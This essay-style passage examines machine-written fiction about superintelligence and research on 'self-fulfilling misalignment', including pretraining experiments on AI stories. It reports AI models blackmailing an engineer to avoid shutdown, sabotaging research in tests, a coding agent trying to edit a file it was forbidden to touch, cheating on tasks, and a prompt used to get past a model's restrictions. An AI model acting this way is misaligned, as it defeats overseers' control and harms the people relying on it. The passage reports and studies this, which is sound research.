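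Shanahan answers that the model is playing a role. He set out this account in 2023 with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, using the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can play without any object fixed in advance. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Similarly, the model's character may not be fixed when a conversation begins, and the conversation narrows down which character is speaking.

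Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to two long exchanges that Shanahan had with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The first, of about 43,000 words, covered consciousness and the self, and the second, of 14,000 words, covered the end of the world and related religious themes. At each turn, the chatbot receives the whole conversation so far, laid out like a theatre script, and continues it. Shanahan and Singler trace the chatbot's imagery to scripture, new religious movements, science fiction and the posts of small online communities.

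Early in the first conversation, Shanahan invited Claude to write a story about its own situation. Claude wrote about Charlie, an AI assistant that longs to talk more freely but works under the "ever-present eyes" of an organisation. Shanahan was using a prompt that Mikhail Samin had devised and posted on LessWrong, which served to get past the model's restrictions and already suggested that somebody might be watching. That prompt made a story about a watched machine with a secret likely, whether or not Claude has longings of its own, so the story need not be a disguised confession.

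Some statements can be checked against how the program runs. If a commercial chatbot in early 2024 claimed that it often thought about human history, the claim could not mean what it would from a person, because no computation took place between the chatbot's turns. Shanahan and Singler note that later releases had partly changed this. In the text that Project Narrative (2025) reads aloud, the narrator of OpenAI's story calls itself "an aggregate of human phrasing" and says it spoke with Mila for months. The first claim is a fair description of a language model, though the model could have taken it from any number of articles, and the second is true only in the story.

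The narrator may be unreliable even about its instructions. It begins by admitting that it was told to "be metafictional, be literary, be about AI and grief, and above all, be original", but the published prompt does not ask for originality. Either OpenAI had also given the model a system prompt that Altman did not post, or the model invented the instruction because it made a better sentence.

Its most machine-like image is also doubtful evidence. The narrator hears its constraints "humming like a server farm at midnight", which sounds like a report from inside a computer. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) treats humming as a habit of machine prose. The article also finds humming in "The Serpent in the Grove", a prize-winning story that opens among bees and vines, and attributes the story to AI. The prize's organisers replied that all the shortlisted writers had denied using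 AI. If the attribution is right, the narrator's image probably reflects a habit of style rather than anything about being a computer.

Some developers have trained their models to deny being conscious, and others allow a more open discussion. Shanahan and Singler could not rule out that Anthropic had trained Claude on example answers to questions about the mind. A model's denial that it is conscious is therefore no better evidence than a claim that it is. Shanahan and Singler do not conclude that the output is meaningless, and they reject the view that models only repeat scraps of text, since a web search often finds no match for a model's sentences. They also leave open what a model is. The role-play account is mainly a warning not to take what the character says about itself as true of the program.

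Some evidence suggests that models can report on themselves. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described experiments in which he inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept, though they failed most of the time. Lindsey could check their answers because he knew what he had inserted. Readers of "A Machine-Shaped Hand" cannot make a similar check because they have only the text.

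The text can still be evidence about the model that wrote it. If a model writes 100 stories about superintelligence from a neutral prompt and the machine is lonely in 70 of them, the pattern may reflect which stories were common in the training text, or which tone the developers rewarded. It would not show that the model is lonely, or that a superintelligence would be.

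## How new machine-written futures are

When a writer asks a language model for a new picture of superintelligence, the model draws on the old ones it learned from. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a study in *The Atlantic* that found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in a training set for Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

A model asked for new stories about superintelligence may return the saviour or destroyer that the writer wanted to get away from, which would undermine the whole method. In pretraining, the model learns which stories are common. In post-training, developers reward the answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of what is familiar.

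### How a common ending crowds out a rare one

Suppose a model has learned three endings for a story about a superintelligence. It assigns probability 0.6 to the machine destroying humanity, 0.3 to the machine rescuing humanity, and 0.1 to the machine breaking up into thousands of small services that argue with one another. If the model picks endings at these rates, about ten stories in 100 will have the third one.

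Most programs that run language models have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the rates:

new probability of an ending = p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the endings)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. It then divides each by their sum, 0.46, which gives the endings probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that a writer who reads 20 stories will meet the arguing services at least once falls from 88 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 36 per cent at 0.5.

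She could raise the temperature to 2, which would change the probabilities of the three endings to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. But a real model applies temperature to every word, not to whole endings, so a high temperature makes odd words more likely in every sentence, and the story may stop making sense before its ending becomes unusual.

Post-training can sharpen the probabilities in the same way. In "Verbalized Sampling" (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues reported that people who rate a model's answers lean towards typical text even when the alternatives are equally good. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus α × log p, where p is its probability after pretraining and α is the strength of the raters' preference for the familiar. Post-training usually pulls the model towards high rewards, while a second term, with weight β, holds it near its pretrained probabilities. Among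 answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

p^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the three endings again get probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This time the temperature is still 1, so the writer can't tell from her settings that the probabilities have changed.

The calculation assumes that raters like all three endings equally. If they prefer hopeful stories, the model could write the rescue more often than the destruction, even though the rescue was not the most common ending in its training text.

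### Prose, plot and concept

When people call a machine's story original, they often don't distinguish between its prose, its plot and its concept. A model could improve the prose of *The Terminator* by rewriting it in beautiful sentences, and change the plot by moving the war to a monastery and having a piano tuner end it. The concept would still be one hostile machine with a plan. Chiang's "Catching crumbs from the table" has almost no plot, but its concept is different, because its greater minds neither rule people nor rescue them.

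The philosopher Margaret Boden made a similar distinction. She defined creativity as coming up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and divided it into combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style of thinking, and transforming that style. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) apply these categories to machines in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*. They argue that a model trained to follow existing text can at most combine and explore, and that transformation would probably need a different kind of training.

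Their argument holds better for a model's typical answers than for its rare ones, since a model that gives an odd ending 2 per cent of the time still writes it now and then. A new concept can also come from combining existing ones. Drexler's picture of AI as many services, for example, joined two ideas that engineers already had. More usefully, Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that an output may be new to the person reading it without being new to anybody else. Someone who has never heard of *Solaris* might credit a model with inventing the idea of an ocean that humans cannot understand.

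### What the models' stories had in common

*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023), an early comparison of stories by people and models, uses 250 that American crowdworkers wrote in June 2019, before they had access to language models, and 80 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in March 2023. Both groups continued the same two openings, in which a human creates an artificial human and either the creator or another human falls in love with it. The models' stories tended to start with "Once upon a time" and a brilliant scientist in an invented city, and to end with a moral such as "love knows no boundaries". GPT-3.5's stories hardly differed from one another. The crowdworkers were not professional writers, but one had two artificial humans fall in love with each other, and two others had the creation replace its creator.

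On gender and sexuality, though, the models departed further from tradition than the crowdworkers did. The inventor in this kind of story is nearly always a man, but was a woman in 25 per cent of the models' stories and 10 per cent of the crowdworkers'. Same-sex couples appeared in 12.5 per cent of the models' stories, all of them by GPT-4, and in 7.3 per cent of the crowdworkers'. The developers' efforts to reduce bias may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, post-training does not always push a model towards the most common story.

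Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* that GPT-4 tended to write happy endings. They gave it the disguised titles, genres and opening situations of 819 recent films and asked for synopses. People trained in story analysis then sorted 440 human and machine synopses by how the main character's fortunes change. Fortunes fell steadily in 14.6 per cent of the human plots and 1.3 per cent of GPT-4's, and rose steadily in 4.4 per cent of the human plots and 13.0 per cent of GPT-4's. Tian and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the reason.

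Beguš likewise found few stories in which love between a human and a machine failed. People who worry about inherited frames may therefore be worrying about the wrong one. If asked to write about a superintelligence without further guidance, a model of this kind could well lean towards a friendly machine that people learn to accept. Banerjee's symbiosis differs from Hollywood's usual endings, but it may be one of the most likely endings for a polite model to write.

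Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers (2025) found an even narrower preference when they had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. In nearly all of them, a character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. The stories favoured stability over change, which is a drawback when using the model to help people imagine superintelligence.

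### Likeness that one reader cannot see

A single reader may not notice any of this. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4, and another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty than stories written without help, but the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

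*Echoes in AI* (2025) shows how the loss happens. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of a short Franz Kafka tale in which a man asks a policeman for directions, and 16 of them mentioned a bakery as a landmark. A reader might enjoy that detail in one continuation but find it less inspired by the tenth time. Larger plot elements also recurred, in different words and a different order, so counting repeated words does not measure the problem.

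*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, argued that different models mostly repeat the same things. In its best-known example, many models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these results in September in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Several methods of analysis, including labeling each answer by what it compares time to, contradicted the division into two groups. They also objected to using answers to unrelated requests as the comparison, because any two metaphors about time, whoever wrote them, will resemble each other more than either resembles advice about plumbing. Some similarity remained, but they attributed much of the original finding to the models answering the same request.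 They do not claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

Their objection is weaker against studies in which people and models answer the same request, such as Beguš's. The largest of these, *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), took 10,272 published short stories, used Gemini to work out a premise from each, and gave the premises to five models. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each. GPT-5.1 compared stories in a separate sample and proposed questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. Another model then answered 304 of these questions for every story.

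| Feature of the story | Human (%) | AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52 | 77 |
| There are no subplots | 57 | 79 |
| The protagonist's choice settles the plot | 46 | 69 |
| The ending is an inner understanding or acceptance | 27 | 47 |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59 | 38 |

These habits could matter a good deal in a story about superintelligence. A tidy plot resolved by one character's choice has little room for thousands of machines that disagree, or for a court case that goes on for years without a verdict.

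Among the six stories written from each premise, the human one was the most unusual 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Using several models adds less variety than one might hope. In a test with 1,377 stories from each source, a program that looked only at narrative choices confused Gemini's and DeepSeek's stories 429 times.

Some separation was bound to appear, however, because GPT-5.1 chose questions that separated the sources. The human stories also came from many authors, while each model wrote more than 10,000 stories. And each model's stories vary more than Russell and colleagues' word "cluster" suggests. On their scale, a model's stories lay about 27 from their own centre, while the centres of the human stories and a model's stories were 6.6 apart on average.

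### Better prose and wider plots

The evidence that models can write well is stronger. Clarke and Shanahan got more literary prose from GPT-4 by giving it more elaborate prompts. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked graduates of writing programmes and several models to imitate 50 well-known authors in short passages. Expert readers, who did not know which passages were written by models, strongly preferred the graduates' work at first. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages. The result is impressive as evidence about prose, but imitating a known author is very different from having a new idea.

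Machine-written fiction may also have impressed the judges of a human competition. The New Statesman attributes the prize-winning story "The Serpent in the Grove" to a machine. The AI detector Pangram rated the story as wholly AI-written, but a detector's rating does not prove that it was.

Russell and colleagues tested whether improving a story's prose also changes its narrative choices. They had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple passages and needless explanation. Their program, which ignored style, scored 95.5 out of 100 at distinguishing the original versions from human stories, and 93.9 with the rewritten versions. The editing left most of the narrative choices unchanged.

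Changing the request is a better way to vary plots. Zhang and colleagues, whose account of raters' tastes appears above, proposed "verbalized sampling", in which the user asks for five stories and the probability of each, instead of one story. A model asked for a single story tends to write the most typical one, but asking for several with probabilities usually produces a range. In creative writing, this raised their measure of diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times. The user can also ask only for stories with a probability below 10 per cent. The model generates these probabilities as text and they may be wrong, but the method only needs the stories to vary more.

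Tian and colleagues improved diversity by 45 per cent by prompting the model to consider the shape of the plot. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably widened the range of answers, and they rejected the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that only changes to training can solve the problem.

A prompt can also widen the concept of superintelligence, but then the person who wrote it may deserve the credit. If a writer tells a model that the superintelligence must be many machines with no common goal, the model will probably write a story that fits. The writer has already dropped two assumptions, and the model works out the consequences. That could still be valuable, since working out consequences is much of what a novelist does.

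### The Unslop contest

In 2026 the company Hyperstition held a contest to find out whether fiction written entirely by AI could be good. Rachel Horst, in *Machining Friction*, quotes the invitation she received as a semi-finalist. Entries had to be under 10,000 words and arrive by 30 April, and nobody could edit the model's output. The organisers paid for access to a model and asked for new "prompt harnesses", meaning systems of linked prompts, source texts and rounds of revision.

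Horst thinks the trouble with machine-written fiction is that its parts are replaceable. She took the line "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts" from OpenAI's story about grief and got eleven substitutes from ChatGPT, including "a republic of voices" and "a congress of whispers". She argues that any of them would leave the story unchanged.

A reader on the forum The Motte names the winner as "The June". In that reader's summary, a man can turn his experiences into food, and worse experiences make better dishes, so he breaks up with his wife to cook the tastiest one. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* gives a critic's first impression that the work was "not slop, but it's also not especially good". Gwern, who analysed the results, was not sorry to have read the best entries and thought careful editing could make them worth rereading. The reader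 on The Motte complained of pointless metaphors in almost every sentence.

People also had plenty to do despite the ban on editing. A finalist who writes as self_made_human said on The Motte that he had supplied a lot of his own writing and revised his system dozens of times. He had to read hundreds of thousands of tokens, or pieces of words, along the way.

The entries ranged from urban horror to martial-arts comedy and fairy tales, but Gwern found that a large share could be read as allegories about chatbots, typically about a powerless AI that deserves more freedom. In "The Tallyman", for instance, a supernatural debt collector can take neither more nor less than it is owed, and seems to regret this. Most of the judges had not noticed the allegories while reading. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a discussion started by the user networked on the forum Hacker News, quotes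 Gwern's analysis.

Readers in the same discussion disagreed about "The Tallyman". One found no allegory and suspected that the critic was the one with the obsession. Another agreed that the collector stands for an AI but could not find the moral.

If Gwern is right, the models varied the plots but repeatedly used one concept, a capable being whose rules prevent it from acting on its conscience. But he knew that machines had written the stories, and a determined reader could find the same concept in the genie of *Aladdin*. A fairer test would mix the entries with human stories in the same genres and ask readers who do not know who wrote each story to mark any allegory they find.

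"The June" also opens with a medal for a man who has devoted his life to "the preservation of feeling". Three of the first stories in the Frontier Fiction Archive were about saving or processing memories. Both collections are small, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

### Testing for a new concept

The table shows what each study mainly measured, and with which models.

| Study | Models | Mainly measured |
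|---|---|---|
| Beguš | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Plot, and some assumptions about gender |
| Clarke and Shanahan | GPT-4 | Prose |
| Doshi and Hauser | GPT-4 | Ratings of whole stories, and their likeness |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4 | Plot |
| Rettberg and Wigers | GPT-4o mini | Plot |
| *Echoes in AI* | GPT-4, Llama 3 | Plot |
| *Artificial Hivemind* | Many models, from 2025 or earlier | Likeness of short answers |
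| Chakrabarty and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Prose |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and others | Variety of short texts |
| Russell and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others | Plot, with prose measured separately |

Developers have since released successors to all the models the table names by version, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the figures may not hold for the newest models. None of the studies measured whether a story contains a new concept of superintelligence. A study of current models could measure this using mostly existing methods.

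The experimenter would collect, say, 200 stories about superintelligence from a model prompted with a plain request, 200 from the same model using verbalized sampling, and 200 by people. An editor would remove names and other clues to the source. Two coders would then mark whether each story keeps or drops each of the five assumptions that saviour and destroyer stories usually share, one of which is that the machine is a single agent. They would cite a passage to support each mark.

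The coders' agreement needs a correction for luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 92 per cent of the marks and would agree on 50 per cent by guessing, κ is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.84. Russell and colleagues found the same value when comparing people's answers with their model's on 240 items, so a model might do most of the coding while people check a sample. Its agreement with people would need to be tested again for this task, because whether a machine cares about people is harder to judge than whether a story has subplots.

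If a story can keep or drop each of five assumptions, there are 2^5, or 32, possible patterns. To measure variety, the experimenter can take the share of stories with each pattern, square the shares and divide 1 by their sum. If 100 stories take place in 100 different settings but all keep the same assumptions, the result is 1. If four patterns have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the result is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3, even if all the stories are set in the same hospital.

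Variety alone does not make a concept new. A model could write a story with the same pattern as *Solaris*, which would differ from *The Terminator*, but Lem published that pattern more than sixty years ago. The experimenter therefore has to code a sample of existing fiction too, and look for patterns in the machine-written stories that the sample lacks. The coders should also describe anything the checklist does not cover. For example, a story about a superintelligence that exists for only one hour a year and has to leave notes for itself might keep all five assumptions and still be new.

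## Stories about AI as training data for AI

A story about AI may affect AI itself. After publication, the story or a plot summary can enter the text that developers use for pretraining, and a model may learn from it how an AI behaves.

A hyperstition is a story that helps make itself true because people believe it or act on it. The word comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of theorists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. For example, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. A story about AI can help make itself true even if nobody believes it, since a developer who thinks *The Terminator* is silly may still train a model on thousands of pages about it.

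Suppose a freshly pretrained model has to continue the sentence "The engineers told the AI that they would switch it off at noon." The most likely continuation depends on what machines do in such scenes in the training text, and machines in novels seldom accept being switched off. When a commercial chatbot replies, it is also continuing a text about an AI, the conversation so far. Post-training makes the continuation helpful and polite in the situations it covers, but in others the model may fall back on what it learned earlier about AIs in general.

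In March 2025, Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, named this worry "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, and the name has stayed in use. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what an AI system's developers or users intend. Turner argues that if pretraining text mostly describes misaligned AIs, models trained on it may become misaligned as a result. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that one to ten people work on the problem full time.

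Turner also noticed that many kinds of misbehaviour seen in models closely match earlier predictions in blog posts and papers. The writers may have correctly worked out what AI systems would do, or the systems may have learned the behaviour from their predictions. Researchers can't tell which by studying a model already trained on the predictions, so they have to train several models that differ only in the text about AI in their training data.

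### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with small models that cost about $35,000 each to train. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better-quality text.

Tice and colleagues trained four models. The first was trained on the pretraining text unchanged. For the second, they removed documents about AI using a blocklist that included "Skynet" and "HAL 9000" and flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The third was trained on the unchanged text plus documents in which an AI gives in to a temptation, such as hiding its goals or avoiding a shutdown. For the fourth, they added documents in which an AI faces the same temptations and resists. The additions made up about 1 per cent of the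 text.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' official goals, or make it loyal to the current model's values and hide this from evaluators. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned answer, which in this example is the second. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety, basing the one about the successor on a passage in *AI 2027*. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the added documents described similar scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them.

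The table gives misalignment rates in per cent. Two rows are for extra versions of the model trained on fewer documents in a short final stage of pretraining. The last two columns use only the article questions.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
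| AI documents removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Misbehaving AIs added at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 43 |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

The main result is that the rate fell from 45 to 9 per cent when Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AIs throughout training. It fell about as far on the textbook questions, so the model had not merely memorised what to do in particular scenarios. However, the same program wrote both sets of questions in the same style, so a model that had learned to pick whichever answer mentions telling the developers would do well on both.

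The starting figure of 45 per cent is close to the 50 per cent that a model choosing at random would score. A model that always chose the answer printed first would also score 50, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The unchanged model had the strongest bias towards one position, so part of its score may reflect confusion rather than a tendency to misbehave. The 74 per cent is harder to explain this way because it is well above chance.

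Post-training narrowed the gap between the unchanged model and the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs throughout from 36 percentage points to 22. The latter's rate rose slightly, from 9 to 13 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that it rose because their post-training examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or abusive material, whereas the questions concerned an AI that deceives people or seeks power.

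More surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining ended with a lower rate of misbehaviour than the unchanged model, 27 per cent against 35. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. When the documents were added at the end of pretraining, the harm remained after post-training. Novels about murderous computers are scattered through ordinary pretraining text, so they are more like the documents in the first case.

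Ordinary text about AI seems to have some effect, since the rate fell from 45 to 31 per cent when the researchers removed it. But the blocklist removed news reports and technical papers as well as fiction, so this does not show that novels caused the effect. After post-training, the difference was only 4 percentage points.

Tice and colleagues also tested public models of similar size. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned answer 8 per cent of the time without having been trained on the added documents. Developers can therefore reach a low rate in other ways. The added documents also didn't protect the models from later damage. After the researchers trained them on examples of bad medical advice, all four models started giving alarming answers on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the pretraining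 with different random starting points, and the models were too small for tests in which an AI has to carry out a plan.

### Invented events in the form of fact

The additions were only partly fiction in the usual sense. Language models wrote nearly 15 million documents for the experiment, in forms including research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. One film, *Seed of Alignment*, is about an AI called Lumen that designs its own successors and decides to focus on their values. In a thriller passage, an AI escapes human control, considers conquest and decides to reflect on its purpose instead.

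The news articles were invented too, so all of the documents describe things that never happened, but many present them as fact. One article, with a San Francisco dateline, reports a safety exercise at "NovaAI Safety Lab". A reader who saw it in a newspaper would call it false, not fictional.

Tice and colleagues tested longer stories separately, and these did much worse. One set retold public-domain books with a kindly AI added, and another followed a benevolent being through many times and places. Both sets contained hundreds of millions of tokens. The researchers suggest several reasons. The successful documents closely matched the questions, while the stories were mostly about other situations and spent many words on scenery, plot and other characters. A small model may also be unable to apply an example of good behavior, such as how a kind companion acts on a raft, to a decision about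 its own shutdown.

### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic reached a more favourable view of stories with its own, much larger models. In 2025 it had published tests of AI agents in invented workplaces. In one version, the model's task is to serve American interests, and it can read and send a company's emails. The emails show that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed the person who was going to shut them down.

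In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour in the blackmail test: post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had gaps. They favour the last explanation, because the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the test required the model to act by itself. They think the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. They name science fiction as the most likely source, since so many machines in it behave badly.

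They give some evidence for this from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that post-training had improved the character called Claude but left the model's picture of other AIs mostly unchanged. It does not show where that picture came from. Pretraining text also contains many people who use unpleasant means to avoid being fired, so a model could have learned blackmail from a novel about office workers rather than from stories about AI.

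Kutasov and colleagues first tried training the model on scenarios similar to those it would be tested on. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declines to act unethically. On three tests covering blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime, this lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

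A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice, produced the same improvement. Because these conversations are less like the test, the improvement gives more reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios similar to the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

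Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. This combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, narrating the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism.

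### How much the stories contributed

The drop from 65 to 19 per cent cannot be credited to the stories alone, but Kutasov and colleagues ran two other comparisons. In one, they trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories and no constitutional documents, and it misbehaved significantly less than a model without this training. In the other, they added about 12,000 stories to the constitutional documents, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test and the mixture.

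This is good evidence that the stories had an effect, but weaker evidence that the story form mattered. The 12,000 stories also added about 30 million tokens of text, and Kutasov and colleagues found that more text of this general kind helped. A stricter test would add 30 million tokens of constitutional essays to one model's training and the same amount of stories to another's. A third model could get stories about admirable people with no AI in them. If it improved as much as the model given AI stories, fiction about machines would not be specifically at fault. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any tales of kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

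Even if training on stories about good AIs reduces blackmail by AI models, that does not show that stories about bad AIs caused it, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not show that a lack of aspirin caused the headache.

The two research groups' findings about fiction are partly compatible, because each group compared stories with something different. Tice and colleagues found that stories worked less well than documents written to match their questions, while Kutasov and colleagues found that stories worked better than no stories. Anthropic's models were also more capable, and its stories included the reasons for each decision, which a retelling of *Huckleberry Finn* may not do.

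Neither group measured what a model would do with real power. Anthropic's scenarios are fictional, and a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these tests, but say this does not guarantee safety in other situations. They also found that a trained model describes Claude's beliefs differently from its own. The two descriptions should be the same if post-training had fully joined the model to the character.

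### Five thousand novels

Some of the stories Tice and colleagues tested came from Hyperstition, the company that later ran the Unslop contest. Its founder, Aaron Silverbook, announced in November 2025 that his team had finished 5,000 machine-written novels. Many were familiar tales with an AI added, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a helpful AI companion that never turns evil.

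Silverbook borrowed the plots because models are bad at plotting a whole novel. They leave storylines unfinished and don't stop where the story should end. He found that models given an existing plot and several pages of style advice could produce text that is "nearly enjoyable to read". Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten sent in about 200 plots, but most gave the models too little guidance. For about the first 2,000 novels, Silverbook used chatbots' summaries of popular public-domain fiction, which often confused the models. He therefore took the remaining 3,000 plots from a collection called WikiPlots. He also had the models work three random story conventions into each plot.

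The project had a $5,000 grant, or $1 per novel. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Scott Alexander's announcement. Alexander had also helped write a post that doubted whether such stories matter. Another contributor to the discussion points out that a document describing a trustworthy AI is false when it is written, but becomes true if training on it works.

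The second project avoided the word "AI". The team invented a benevolent being with no existing reputation, rather than trying to outweigh all the bad machines in the training text. They wrote roughly 40,000 short stories about this being, with a placeholder for its name. The settings ranged from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and each story illustrated three of Anthropic's constitutional principles. Some principles were awkward to dramatise. For example, a story about reducing the risk of human extinction seemed to need a villain who wanted extinction, whom the team called Doctor Apocalypse. Geodesic Research, where Tice works, trained a model on many of the stories and then told the model that it was one of these beings.

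*Special Persona Training Hyperstition Progress Report 2* calls the results "mildly positive", which may overstate them. Tice and colleagues report that the model told that it was one of the beings did better than the model trained on unchanged text. But they had also removed documents about AI from the first model's training text, and in the main experiment this filtering alone had lowered the misalignment rate from 45 to 31 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the filtering.

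The report also finds that dense, repetitive statements of the being's goodness seemed to work better than stories. Its writer became more pessimistic that fiction is an efficient way to give an AI a character, and suspected that the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training. Suvin valued science fiction for the reasoning it requires of readers, but the training text that worked best for Tice and colleagues leaves very little to work out, because it states the temptation, the decision and the reasons explicitly.

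Another problem with the method, according to the report, is that a deployed model is not a benevolent spirit, and a developer who tells it that it is one may create confusion later. One reader suggested keeping the angel as a metaphor and describing the model's real situation in those terms, with the server farm as a summoning circle.

### The case for not worrying

Critics told the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, that its story about a hostile AI could help to create one. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group's reply, appeared before the 2026 experiments and argues that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and hardly at all like the Terminator. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which is rare among fictional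 robots.

The group expects post-training to have more influence as developers spend more computing power on teaching models to solve hard problems. This training may produce a determination to succeed that has nothing to do with fiction. The group gives the example of a coding agent at the software company Replit. Users told it not to edit a certain file, but it kept looking for ways to do so and even tried to persuade people to make the change.

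The AI Futures Project also discusses an earlier experiment in which Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents describing how often it cheats on tasks. Claude then cheated more. But the documents came late in training, where they have more effect than in the middle of pretraining, and even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The AI Futures Project adds that a single new story is "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the text that models already learn from.

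The 2026 results count against part of this case. Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of good documents survived post-training, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their constitutional documents lasted through further training with rewards. The AI Futures Project had cited Claude 4 as a well-behaved model, but Anthropic found that this model family behaved well in conversation, which the safety training covered, and worse when it acted alone.

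Other results support the sceptics. The misbehaving AIs that Tice and colleagues added throughout pretraining did no lasting harm, and the most efficient remedy Anthropic found was a set of advice conversations used in post-training. An individual author's stories would also make up very little of a model's training data. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens in pretraining, and matching that would take more than 400,000 of the Hyperstition short stories they used, which average about 12,000 tokens each. Developers can have more influence because they choose what a model is trained on and when. Anthropic saw an effect from only 14 million tokens of stories.

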